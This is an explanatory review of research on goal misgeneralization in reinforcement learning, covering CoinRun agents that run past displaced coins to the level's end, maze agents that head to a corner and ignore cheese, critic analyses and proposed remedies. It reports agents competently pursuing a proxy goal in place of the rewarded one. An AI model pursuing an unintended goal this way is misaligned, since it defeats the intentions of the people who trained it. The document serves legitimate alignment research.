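# Which goal cue a reinforcement learning agent follows when two cues always coincide in training

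## Two cues that predict the same reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. A designer writes the reward into the code of an environment, often a simple video game. For example, the code might reward the agent for touching a coin. An algorithm then adjusts the agent until it collects the coin reliably. Problems can arise when the coin always appears with another cue. If the coin is at the right-hand end of every game in training, an agent that heads for the coin and an agent that heads for the right-hand end collect the same reward, and nobody can tell them apart until someone moves the coin.

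Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, moved the coin away from the end of the course. Their agent mostly ran past it to the end, as skilfully as before. They describe this and a handful of similar cases as the first empirical demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal other than the one it was rewarded for. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 varied the objects, the order of training and the share of training games in which the two targets are separated.

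A goal cue is any feature of the scene that an agent could use to decide where to go, such as an object, place, direction, colour or shape. The rewarded object is the one that triggers the reward when the agent collects it, such as the coin. A correlated cue is a goal cue that coincides with the rewarded object in training but triggers no reward itself, such as the right-hand end.

### Agents, levels and return

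At each step an agent receives an observation, usually a small image of the game, and takes an action. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and in all the experiments discussed here that rule is a neural network. The games are procedurally generated, meaning that a program lays out a new maze or obstacle course on demand. A level is one such layout, played for one episode. Several experiments adapt games from Procgen, a suite of 16 environments. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) notes that Procgen levels can differ in layout, visual appearance and starting positions. Langosco and colleagues normally trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps.

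The return of an episode is its total reward, with later reward counting for less. For a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$ under a reward function $R$, the expected return is

$$V^R(\pi;\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big],$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and the action at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. Regret is the shortfall from the best achievable return in the same level:

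$$G^R(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

In hard levels, an agent can have both low reward and low regret. For example, an agent in a maze with no route to the goal earns no reward but has zero regret, because no policy could have done better.

Training uses a policy gradient algorithm. The current policy plays a batch of levels, then the algorithm estimates which small change to the network's weights would raise the expected return, makes that change and repeats the process. Most work on cue choice uses proximal policy optimization (PPO). The survey *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) ranks PPO as the most widely used algorithm among those that learn only from the current policy's own play. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) describes PPO's characteristic clipping rule, which removes the incentive to change the policy too much in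 one update.

PPO trains an actor, which is the policy, alongside a critic, which estimates the future return from a given state. The algorithm makes an action more likely when it turned out better than the critic's estimate. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning into Single-Batch Datasets* (2025) points out that the critic has no function after training. The actor alone decides where the agent goes in a test. The actor and critic can end up tracking different cues, as they did in the coin experiment.

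Two runs of the same recipe may also end differently, because each run starts from random weights and draws random levels. The run's seed is the number that fixes both. A finding about cue choice needs to recur across several seeds before it can be attributed to the training method.

### Perfect correlation

The agent receives reward only as a number, with no description of what the number is for, so the algorithm cannot distinguish between two goals that always yield the same number.

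CoinRun, a Procgen game, is a clear example of this. In the original rules, set out in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the player starts at the far left and must get past saws, enemies and chasms to reach the coin at the far right. Langosco and colleagues gave the agent 10 points for touching the coin, which ended the episode, and no other reward. They used a discount factor of 0.999. The table applies this reward and discount factor to five levels with invented step counts.

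| Level | Where the coin lies | Steps before touching it | Return of "go to the coin" | Return of "go to the end" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | At the end | 50 | 9.51 | 9.51 |
| Training 2 | At the end | 80 | 9.23 | 9.23 |
| Training 3 | At the end | 120 | 8.87 | 8.87 |
| Test 1 | Halfway, on the only path | 40 | 9.61 | 9.61 |
| Test 2 | Halfway, on a side ledge | 40 | 9.61 | 0 |

The last two columns agree in every training level, even after discounting, because both policies take the same steps. Adding any number of levels of this kind would not change this. The correlation is perfect, meaning that the correlated cue coincides with the rewarded object in every training level, so pursuing either one earns the same return and reward gives no reason to prefer either.

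Moving the coin does not always break the tie. In the first test level an agent bound for the end runs into the coin on its way and collects the full reward. What matters is whether pursuing the correlated cue costs anything, and Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, turned this into a formal classification of levels. Let $R$ be the reward for the rewarded object and $\tilde R$ an imagined reward for the correlated cue. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for $\tilde R$ is also optimal for $R$:

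$$\arg\max_{\pi}V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)\subseteq\arg\max_{\pi}V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

Otherwise the level is distinguishing, also called separating. In one environment, a mouse in a maze earns reward for reaching a piece of cheese, and the top left corner is the correlated cue. Levels with the cheese in that corner are non-distinguishing, and most levels with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing.

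The inclusion is required in only one direction because Abdel Sadek and colleagues wanted to know whether training in a level ever discourages the pursuit of the correlated cue. Whether some cheese-seeking policies would do badly at reaching the corner doesn't affect that. Their full name for a separating level includes the word "possibly" because a level counts as separating if even one policy that is optimal for reaching the corner loses reward. Suppose two equally short routes lead to the corner, the cheese lies on one of them, and the episode continues after the mouse has eaten. A corner-seeking mouse that takes the cheese route loses nothing, but one that takes the other route does, so the level is separating. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also allow for a tolerance $C$, calling a level $C$-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the correlated cue falls more than $C$ short of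 the best return for the rewarded object. With $C=0$ every level belongs to one of the two classes, while a positive $C$ leaves some levels in neither.

The separating fraction $\alpha$ is the share of training levels that come from a generator built to separate the cues. Perfect correlation means $\alpha=0$. In practice the generators are approximate, and one that places cheese at random will sometimes put it on the mouse's path to the corner.

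*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), which is mainly about training AI systems to report their beliefs honestly, defines ambiguity for whole training environments instead of single levels. A training environment is ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same set of optimal policies under every distribution available in training. This is stricter than the inclusion above because it must hold in both directions. The paper derives an impossibility result from this definition. Suppose an environment is ambiguous between the intended objective and another that diverges from it badly elsewhere. A training method that is indifferent among all agents that are optimal in training may then output one that optimises the other objective in new situations.

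Friedl and colleagues establish that the wrong outcome is possible, but not how often it happens or which cue an actual network will follow. Each combination of network and training algorithm has an inductive bias, a tendency to settle on some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. When the two cues are perfectly correlated, this bias determines which one the agent follows, and it takes an experiment to find out which.

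### The wrong goal or lost skill

An agent can do badly in a new level without pursuing a wrong goal, for example by falling into a chasm, getting stuck in a corner or wandering about. These are capability failures, and older research on generalization mostly dealt with them. Langosco and colleagues consider goal misgeneralization more dangerous, because an agent that keeps its skills can use them to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incompetent agent can only cause accidents.

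They define goal misgeneralization as behaviour that earns low reward in the new environment but looks goal-directed. To make "goal-directed" precise, they used a method that Laurent Orseau and co-workers published in 2018, which compares two probabilities for the path $\tau$ that an agent has walked. The first, $p_{\text{agt}}$, is the probability that a walker heading towards some goal would take that path, averaged over all the goals it might have. The second, $p_{\text{dev}}$, is the probability that a device would take it, averaged over all possible devices, where a device is a fixed rule that responds to the kind of cell directly in front of it. Behaviour counts as goal-directed if $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)>p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average.

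Langosco and colleagues tested this on a 20-by-20 grid. A path straight to the goal's former position had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, the same as a path to its true position. A path imitating a capability failure, which moved at random unless it reached a memorised route, had a probability of 0.0674. The probabilities are clearly separated, but the researchers generated the paths by script, so the test checks the definition and provides no evidence about trained networks. They also acknowledge that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, and they don't specify how low a reward must be to count as "low".

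Friedl and colleagues replace the test of goal-directedness with a requirement that the agent act optimally. Under their definition, an agent misgeneralizes if it is optimal for the training objective during training, but in new situations is optimal for some other objective and does very badly on the original one. No trained network fully meets that standard, since even good agents sometimes get stuck.

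Experimenters therefore use rougher signs. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues counted a capability failure when the agent died or got stuck on levels like those in training. They counted goal misgeneralization when the agent missed a displaced coin but still reached the end of the level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested each agent on levels that separated the two cues and scored it twice, once by the true reward and once by the reward it would have earned if the correlated cue had been rewarded instead. A low score on the true reward and a high score on the other suggests a wrong goal. If both scores are low, the agent has probably lost its skill.

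### When a correlated cue can win

Langosco and colleagues suggest that goal misgeneralization requires two conditions. First, the training environment must be diverse enough to teach robust skills, because an agent trained on too little variety tends to memorise action sequences and fail elsewhere. Second, some other feature must correlate with the rewarded object in training but not later. Meeting both conditions does not guarantee that the agent learns a wrong goal. Both are easy to meet, because almost any real task calls for varied training and complex environments contain many correlated features.

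Training on thousands of different obstacle courses makes an agent better at getting past obstacles, but if the coin is always at the end, those courses can't show whether the goal is to get the coin or to reach the end. Varied layouts therefore give the agent the skill that goal misgeneralization requires, but don't prevent it. Only varying the coin's position can, and in CoinRun, doing so in a small share of levels helped a great deal.

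One reason an agent might learn the correlate before the rewarded object, according to Langosco and colleagues, is that the correlate may depend on features that are simpler or that the network's inductive bias favours. In CoinRun, "keep moving right" is the same instruction in every frame, while a coin is a small patch of pixels that the network must first learn to find.

Their other reason is density, meaning that the correlate may occur more often than the reward. They illustrate it with a maze of keys and chests. Only opening a chest earns reward, and each chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that collected every key did well. At test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Langosco and colleagues think keys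 became a goal partly because the agent succeeds with them more often. It gets a key whenever it touches one, but it can open a chest only if it already holds a key.

Both reasons are expectations, and the 2022 experiments did not test one against the other. Density is also hard to apply to CoinRun, because it depends on what the network has learned. The correlate is denser than the coin if the network has learned to move right, which the agent can do at almost every step. If it has learned to reach the end of the level, that goal is exactly as sparse as reaching the coin, because the agent reaches both at the same moment.

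### How to measure a preference

In the basic test, the experimenter stops a trained agent's learning, puts the two cues in different places and records which one the agent reaches first. The test requires many levels, because in any single level one cue may just be nearer or easier to reach.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran the test on a large scale. They trained agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in small mazes, then placed each agent in mazes with two objects. They used 24 different objects, which made 276 pairs, and ran 100 episodes per pair. For each pair, they recorded how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps. Counting the episodes that ended with neither object makes it possible to distinguish a preference from aimless behaviour.

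When one cue is an object and the other is a place or a direction, counting how often an agent reaches the object can overstate its interest in it. In CoinRun, an agent that ignores coins will still bump into some of them. Langosco and colleagues estimated this chance pickup rate by working out how often an agent would have captured an invisible coin. Suppose an agent picks up the coin in 45 of 100 test levels and the chance rate is 40%. Only the 5 percentage points above chance are evidence that the agent pursues the coin, although the raw count could suggest that it is divided between two goals.

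The largest possible difference depends on the chance rate, which matters when comparing environments. With a chance rate of 40 per cent, an agent that never misses a coin shows a difference of only 60 percentage points. If an agent goes for the coin in a share $q$ of levels and ignores it in the rest, its pickup rate is $p=q+(1-q)b$, where $b$ is the chance rate, so $q=(p-b)/(1-b)$. In the example, $q$ is about 8 per cent. To account for accidental pickups in a maze test with two objects, Langosco and colleagues instead left out the episodes in which the agent had to pass through one object to get to the other.

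A test of this kind compares only the cues that the experimenter thought to separate. If an agent runs past a displaced coin to the end of the level, it is not following the coin, but it might be following a direction or looking for the tall wall that stands at the end of every level. Langosco and colleagues raised this possibility about their own agent, and they needed another test that separated the wall from the direction to resolve it.

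## CoinRun, where the coin always lies at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple platform game that researchers at OpenAI built to measure how well agents handle levels they have never played. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) describes the original version. As in the later Procgen version, only the coin earns reward. Hitting an obstacle kills the player, and a level ends when the player touches the coin, dies or reaches 1,000 steps. An optimal player needs between 50 and 500 steps. The generator draws a difficulty from 1 to 3 for each level, which affects how many sections the level has, how large they are and how often obstacles appear.

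At each step the agent receives a 64 by 64 pixel colour image centred on the player. The image shows only the player's surroundings, so in a long level the coin stays out of sight until the player gets near the end. A single image also doesn't show how fast the player is moving, which the agent needs to know to time its jumps. Cobbe and colleagues therefore painted two small squares in the upper left corner of the image, one for horizontal and one for vertical speed.

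Because only part of the level is visible at a time, an agent that pursues the coin and one that pursues the right-hand end must both run right until the coin appears. They can differ only in frames that show the coin, and in training those frames come at the end of the level, where running right leads to the coin anyway.

Cobbe and colleagues also measured how many levels an agent needs before its skill carries over to new ones. With 100 training levels, the better of their two standard networks solved 99% of the levels it had trained on but only 67% of new ones. With 16,000 training levels, it solved 98% of both. Langosco and colleagues used a network from the same family and 100,000 levels of the later Procgen version, so memorised layouts probably don't explain their agent's behaviour.

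The original benchmark could not show which cue an agent follows, because its test levels, though new, also had the coin at the far right.

### The displaced coin

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent's network had no memory and saw one frame at a time. Its actor and critic shared an image-processing network. Each training run played 256 copies of the game in parallel and took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. For the test, the researchers put the coin in a random place that the player could reach. The agent had not trained on such levels.

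The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, picking up a coin only when it happened to run into one. The researchers report the same behavior across several seeds and describe the agent's goal as "move right".

### Random coins in a few training levels

Langosco and colleagues then trained several agents, varying the share of training levels in which the coin was placed at random. They counted capability failures on levels like those in training, and goal misgeneralization on levels where the coin was always placed at random.

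The agent missed the coin less often as the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin grew. Even at 2%, the smallest non-zero share tested, it ran past the coin only about a third as often as at zero, according to the first public version of the study, from 2021. But the agent died or got stuck somewhat more often as the share rose, so learning the better goal may have taken away some of its skill.

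In the final version, Langosco and colleagues write that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels "greatly improved" goal generalization and that more randomization helped further. The further improvement implies that 2% reduced the failure but did not eliminate it. The researchers tested nothing between zero and 2%, so a smaller share might also have helped.

These agents had an advantage over the one in the main experiment because a few of their training levels came from the same generator as the test levels. The test therefore measured how much an agent learns from a rare kind of level when the common kind is consistent with more than one goal, rather than how it behaves in a situation it has never met.

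### Coins that the agent hits by accident

Langosco and colleagues compared their agents' results with the rate at which an agent would pick up an invisible coin by chance. Even the agent trained with every coin at the end of the level missed coins less often than this baseline predicted, so it may have had a weak tendency to seek them. However, the comparison works only if both rates treat deaths the same way. The researchers did not count a death before reaching the coin as goal misgeneralization.

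In their paper *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with the same number of training levels and steps. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels with randomly placed coins. A crude policy they wrote for comparison, which ignores the image and randomly moves right, jumps right or moves down and right, got it in 55.50%. They note that their agent's score is quite different from the one in the original study. A researcher from that study confirmed that the two teams had used different baselines, but considered the new scoring method reasonable.

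The difference of 3.63 percentage points is too large to be sampling noise, since its standard error would be about 0.3 points with 50,000 levels for each policy. If an interest in coins explained the whole difference, the agent would have gone for the coin in about 8% of levels, after correction for accidental pickups.

A simpler explanation is that the trained agent survives longer and covers more ground, so it hits more coins even if it ignores them. A policy that moves at random soon runs into a monster or gets stuck, so it never reaches many of the places where a coin might lie. The random policy therefore understates how often the trained agent would hit a coin by chance, and the 8% figure overstates how much the agent seeks coins.

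Armstrong and colleagues think better survival plausibly explains the gap, and they watched the agent play to check. In one level, it jumped up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin lay in view behind it. This is only one level, but the agent did not turn back for the coin even though it had nothing else left to do.

A cleaner test keeps the agent's skill constant. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, a DeepMind study, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) ran their own trained agents in levels with a visible coin and again in levels with an invisible one. The average reward, over ten seeds and 1,000 episodes per trained agent, was nearly identical. If the agents had gone out of their way for coins they could see, they would have earned more when the coin was visible. Since the same agents played both versions, differences in survival cannot have hidden an interest in the coin.

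Better survival is therefore the more likely explanation for the gap that Armstrong and colleagues found, although nobody has run the invisible-coin test on their agent.

Accidental pickups also affect how to read the 2% result. An agent can learn something from a randomly placed coin only if running right would miss it. If a right-running agent gets about 59% of such coins anyway, at most 41% of the levels with random coins can penalise it for ignoring them. When 2% of training levels have random coins, that is about 0.8% of all training levels, or some 800 out of 100,000. The estimate is rough because it combines figures from two teams whose scores differed, and because the agent misses some coins by dying. Even so, levels that favoured the coin over the direction probably made up much less than 2% of training levels.

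### The direction or the wall

The test with the invisible coin shows that the agents were not following the coin, but they could still have been heading for the tall wall at the end of the level or simply moving right.

To test whether the agent was heading for the end wall or simply moving right, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. An agent heading for the wall should have stopped there, or turned back after passing through. Their agent reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right through it every time. If those episodes were independent, the true rate of passing through and continuing right is very probably above 97%.

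The result doesn't show whether the agent follows the rule "always move right" or tries to reach the rightmost point it can. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a 2022 post, mentions two ways to tell travelling right from reaching the end of the level. The agent could start somewhere other than the left edge, or the level could end somewhere other than the right edge. Neither the original experiments nor the two replications included such levels.

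### What the critic had learned

The critic in the same network had learned a different cue. Langosco and colleagues took 950 images from various stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without, and recorded the critic's estimate of future reward for each image. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else. A visible coin made no discernible difference to the estimate at any stage.

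They also calculated how strongly a small change in each pixel would affect the estimate. The end wall affected it at least as much as the coin did. This method is imprecise, and in some images enemies and saws also affected the estimate, so the researchers say the coin may have had some influence. The comparison of images with and without coins is stronger evidence because it directly measures the effect of a visible coin.

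A critic predicts reward, and its predictions can be wrong. In training, the agent saw the end wall just before it got the coin. In the test, the critic's estimate stayed high at a wall with no coin beside it, where no reward was coming. The estimate hardly changed when a coin lay directly in the player's path, even though the agent was about to get a reward.

In the levels with a permeable wall, the actor's behavior conflicted with the critic's value estimates. In one typical episode, the estimate peaked around step 35, when the player stood just left of the wall, then fell as the actor moved the player on.

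The actor and critic can disagree even though the critic's estimates guide the actor's training, because the actor learns which actions turn out better than the critic estimated, not the estimates themselves. In CoinRun, running right brought the player closer to both the wall and the coin, so the actor could learn to run right without learning where to stop. Each episode ended when the player touched the coin, so the actor never had to choose whether to continue past the wall, and training never taught it to stop there.

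Langosco and colleagues call what the actor learned a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". The agent was rewarded for reaching the coin, but the critic picked up the wall, which correlates with the coin, and the actor picked up the direction, which correlates with the wall. They conclude that an actor could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true value of every situation. It also follows that inspecting an agent's critic is not a reliable way to find out what the agent pursues, since in this case it would have suggested the wall, which the agent walked through.

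### Coins in the last fifth of the level

Shah and colleagues used a different training setup from the original. They trained agents with V-MPO, another algorithm that learns from the current policy's own play, on almost 100 million levels. Their network included an LSTM, which carries information from one frame to the next. They tested the version of the agent that earned the most reward during each run. With the coin always at the end in training, these agents also learned to reach the end and typically ignored a coin in the middle.

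In this replication, the failure also occurred with V-MPO, so it does not require PPO. An agent with a memory ignored coins too, which rules out the explanation that the original agent ignored them only because it had no memory and forgot them once they left the screen.

Shah and colleagues then varied how far the coin could be from the end. They placed it at random between a chosen starting point and the end of the level, in steps of 10% of the level's length. With a starting point of 80%, the coin could lie 80%, 90% or 100% of the way along. They set its height by dropping it until it landed on something solid. Agents trained with the 80% starting point later collected coins anywhere in the level, including far from any coin they had seen in training.

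Shah and colleagues call this "mild diversity". The coin was never far from the end, but because its three possible positions were equally likely, it lay short of the end in about two thirds of the training levels. The 2% experiment moved the coin in very few levels but could put it anywhere. Neither team varied both the frequency and the distance of the displacements together, so it is still unknown whether 2% would be enough if every displaced coin lay close to the end.

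It is also untested why coins near the end should teach an agent to collect coins everywhere. A plausible reason is that once the coin's position varies, even slightly, the agent has to recognise it by sight to earn the reward reliably. The network applies the same filters to every part of the image, so an agent that can recognise a coin near the end may also recognise one in the middle, and then it only needs to steer towards it.

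In the DeepMind paper, Shah and colleagues write that more diverse training "prevents" goal misgeneralization in CoinRun. Their statement refers to the experiment that varied the coin's range and does not support the stronger claim about 2%. They also point out that any such remedy is limited because designers have to anticipate which features need to vary. This was easy in CoinRun because the researchers had created the ambiguity themselves.

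### Using levels without rewards

Both remedies reward the agent for finding displaced coins during training. Armstrong and colleagues tried to avoid those rewards with the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE), which shows the agent levels with displaced coins without telling it what earns a reward there. ACE is meant to detect that the original reward has two possible meanings and then ask a person which one is right.

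The agent first trains on ordinary levels, where the coin is at the end, and learns which situations bring reward. Each record ACE uses contains the last two images, because the player has momentum, and a grey bar whose shade indicates the action. The agent then explores 50 levels with randomly placed coins, mostly moving right, and saves the images from the first 50 steps of each. ACE compares these with the training records and produces two candidate reward functions. One corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.

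ACE is proprietary, so how it arrives at the two candidates is not public. Armstrong and colleagues say it uses unlabelled data and diversification, which means training several models that fit the same data in different ways. One published method of this kind, DivDis, trains a network with several outputs that must all fit the labelled examples. It penalises the outputs for sharing information on the unlabelled examples, which pushes them to rely on different features.

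A similar approach could work in CoinRun because the unrewarded levels contain images that never occur in training, such as a coin with no wall nearby. Two reward functions that assign the same reward to every training image can assign different rewards to these.

The person then sees one image for each candidate, showing a situation that the candidate rates highly, and picks the one that matches the intended goal. That answer is a single bit of information. Afterwards the agent trains for another 100,000 steps in levels with displaced coins, using the chosen candidate in place of the real reward. A "prudent" version skips the question and tries to maximise the average of the two candidates. Armstrong and colleagues report these results for levels with randomly placed coins:

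| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Percentage points above the crude policy |
|---|---|---|
| Crude policy that moves right at random | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE agent after one human answer | 71.70% | 16.20 |

The researchers describe the last result as a more than fourfold improvement on the standard agent. The margin above the crude policy did grow that much, but the pickup rate itself rose by about 13 percentage points. The ACE agent still failed to get the coin in 28% of levels. It is unclear how much of that shortfall is due to the method, because the paper gives no score for an agent that received real rewards for randomly placed coins throughout training, which would show how many of these coins an agent can realistically reach.

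There is also no comparison with a standard agent given the same extra practice in the new levels. Some of the improvement might come from practice alone, although the ACE agent's behaviour suggests that its goal did change. In the level where the standard agent kept jumping against the wall, the ACE agent went back for the coin. In another level, the coin lay close to some monsters. The standard agent stayed on the left, while the ACE agent jumped straight to the coin, which ended the level before the monsters could reach it.

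The extra training is also some evidence that the standard agent already had most of the skill it needed. Shah and colleagues count a network as capable of a task if a little further training lets it do the task well. The ACE training took 100,000 steps, which is 0.05% of the original 200 million. An agent that had never learned to jump, dodge and land could hardly have learned them so quickly.

The paper's claim to have solved the CoinRun challenge needs independent confirmation. Armstrong and his co-author Rebecca Gorman worked at Aligned AI, which was selling the approach, and outside researchers cannot rerun the algorithm because its details are secret. The evaluation also covers only one game, with one known ambiguity. In a less familiar task, the intended goal might be neither of the two candidates, so no answer to the question would be correct.

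With ACE, the agent still has to encounter levels where the coin is away from the end, because it cannot distinguish the two goals using images from ordinary levels. But nobody has to attach a reward to each of those levels. This could be valuable where new situations are common but feedback about them is hard to collect.

### Why moving right wins

None of these experiments directly tested why the agent learns to move right instead of looking for the coin. They do rule out the possibility that the network cannot learn to seek coins at all, because agents trained with some randomly placed coins did learn to. Cobbe and colleagues also built a harder variant of the game, which scatters several coins across platforms and requires the player to explore, sometimes retracing its steps. Given enough training levels, a network with a memory learned to collect those coins too, although it needed billions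 of steps.

Langosco and colleagues expected an agent to follow a correlate instead of the rewarded object if the correlate is simpler or occurs more often. Moving right occurs more often than reaching the end of the level, so frequency could explain why the actor kept moving right through the wall. Simplicity could explain it equally well, since moving right is also the simplest thing to do.

*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* suggests that training might favour simple goals because more of the possible networks implement them. If a goal fixes only a few of a network's many parameters, the rest can vary freely. In the post's example of a network with three parameters, fixing one leaves a surface of solutions, while fixing two leaves only a line. A training algorithm searching this space is more likely to hit the surface. On this view, the agent learns "go to the end" rather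 than a goal that also involves the coin because "go to the end" fixes fewer parameters.

The two participants present this as a guess in their post. They suggest training a few hundred networks, or repeatedly disturbing a trained one slightly and retraining it, to measure how much of the parameter space each kind of solution occupies. They also suggest setting parts of a network to random values, on the assumption that a complex goal would break more easily. They ran neither experiment. They also acknowledge a gap in their argument, which is that parameters determine a policy and not a goal, and a complicated policy can achieve a simple goal.

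A commenter on the post suspected that the order in which a network learns things matters more than how much room each solution takes up. CoinRun offers some indirect support for this. The crude policy of Armstrong and colleagues got more than half of the randomly placed coins without using any input from the screen, so running right can earn reward before a network has learned to recognise anything. Once an agent has also learned to avoid obstacles, it reaches nearly every coin in training. Recognising coins would then add almost nothing to its return, so training would do little to teach it.

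The two accounts predict different behaviour from an agent that trains first with coins in random places and then with every coin at the end. The agent should keep seeking coins if the order of learning determines which cue it follows, because seeking coins already earns the full reward. If the amount of room determines the cue, the agent should gradually shift to simply running right as training continues. None of the CoinRun studies trained an agent in that order.

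## A maze where the cheese always lies in or near one corner

A CoinRun agent can't see the coin until it has run to the right. In Procgen's Maze game, where a mouse looks for a piece of cheese, every image shows the whole level, so the cheese is in view from the first step. Langosco and colleagues used this game to test whether an agent would still follow a correlated cue when it could always see the rewarded object.

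The generator builds each maze with Kruskal's algorithm, which opens walls at random but only between areas that no route connects yet. The finished maze has no loops, so exactly one route joins any two squares. The mouse starts in the bottom left corner. Reaching the cheese earns 10 points and ends the episode. In the original game the cheese can be anywhere, but Langosco and colleagues kept it in the top right corner throughout training. When they later put it in random places, the mouse ignored it and went to the top right corner. This happened across several seeds.

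As in CoinRun, some pickups are accidental, because the cheese may lie on the only route to the corner. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied mice from this experiment. To find mazes where a mouse had to choose between the cheese and the corner, they drew 10,000 random mazes and discarded those in which the two routes never diverge and those with the cheese in the top right 5 by 5 squares, which left 5,239. An average score over all random mazes therefore overstates how often a mouse gives up the corner for the cheese.

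### A growing region for the cheese

Langosco and colleagues also trained a series of agents with the cheese on a random free square within a square region in the top right corner. The region ranged from 1 to 16 squares wide. The largest mazes measure 25 by 25 squares, so a region 5 squares wide covers 4% of their area and one 16 squares wide covers about 41%.

The larger the region where the cheese could lie in training, the more reward the mice earned in mazes with the cheese anywhere. But they still used location as a guide unless the region was quite large, which somewhat surprised the researchers. In a region of size 5, about 15 of the 25 squares are free of walls, so the cheese is in the corner square in only about one level in fifteen. A mouse that always went to the corner and stopped there would often miss the cheese in training.

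Mini and colleagues found that the networks for sizes 1 and 2 did not pursue cheese outside the top right 5 by 5 squares. A region of size 2 differs little from one of size 1, because the square diagonal to the corner is always a wall, so the cheese is at most one step from the corner. From size 3 upwards, the mice went to distant cheese in at least some mazes.

In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) repeated the series for region sizes 1 to 10, with 75 million training steps instead of 200 million. Their mice also became more likely to seek the cheese when it was in a new place as the region grew.

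The researchers mainly wanted to test a remedy. Two thirds of the way through training, they gave OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo 300 recorded runs and asked how the training setup might mislead the mouse. In 80% of queries, the model answered that the setup did not distinguish the cheese from its location. The researchers then ran the mouse in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, had the language model pick the better run in each of about 1,800 pairs, and trained a reward function on its choices. The mouse spent the rest of training in its original mazes, with this learned reward replacing the real one.

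The remedy raised the test reward at seven of the ten region sizes, most at size 4, but it did not help at size 1, where the two cues are perfectly correlated. It requires some training levels in which the cues do not quite coincide.

### Small shifts in every level or large shifts in a few

Enlarging the region where the cheese can appear breaks the correlation between cheese and corner by shifting the cheese a little in nearly every level. The CoinRun experiment with randomly placed coins moved the coin anywhere, but only in a small share of levels, so the two methods discourage different habits in the agent.

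A mouse could go to the cheese if the cheese is in the top right region, and to the top right corner otherwise. If the region has size 5, it contains the cheese in every training level, so during training this mouse takes the same route and earns the same return as a mouse that seeks cheese anywhere.

Whether a level separates two cues depends on the choice of correlated cue. A large share of the levels with a region of size 5 separate the cheese from the corner square, but none separate it from the cue "the cheese when it is in the top right, otherwise the corner".

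Mixing penalises the second habit directly. Suppose that in 2% of levels the cheese can lie anywhere. In the largest mazes, the cheese falls outside the top right 5 by 5 squares in about 96% of those levels, and a mouse following the rule misses it unless it lies on the way to the corner. Such levels are rare, but they never occur when the cheese is instead spread over a small region.

Spreading the cheese also does little to discourage milder habits, such as a mouse that might visit the corner first and then go to the cheese. With a discount factor of 0.999, each extra step reduces the return by about 0.1%, so a ten-step detour reduces it by about 1%. Some detours are longer, because two squares that are close on the map can be connected only by a long path.

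In CoinRun, however, spreading coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for agents to learn to collect coins anywhere. The difference may come from the images. CoinRun's view follows the player, so a coin near the end of a level looks much like one halfway along. The maze view stays fixed, so the fully connected layers at the end of the network can weight cheese in the top right of the image differently from cheese elsewhere.

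Langosco and colleagues did not try mixing in their maze, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues did in a newer maze where the correlated cue is the top left corner.

### When the mouse goes to the cheese

Mini and colleagues had fifteen of the trained networks, one for each region size from 1 to 15, and studied the size 5 network closely. It has 3.5 million parameters, 15 convolutional layers and no memory. In the 5,239 mazes where the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time, so it was clearly not just running to the corner.

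The researchers call the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner part the decision square. They used logistic regression, which turns several measurements into a probability, to predict from the layout of a maze whether the mouse would reach the cheese. Predicting "cheese" every time is right in 71.4% of mazes. A prediction based on three distances was right in 82.4%:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right square
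- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The mouse was less likely to go to the cheese when any of these distances was greater. The distance from the corner mattered most. Leaving it out lowered accuracy to 75.9%, whereas leaving out either of the others lowered it by less than one percentage point.

*Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Mini and colleagues, 2023), an earlier online account of the same project, describes two mazes that illustrate the mouse's tendency to head for the corner. In one, the mouse detours four squares to reach cheese near the corner. In the other, the cheese is farther from the corner, and the mouse passes it by even though the detour would be only two squares.

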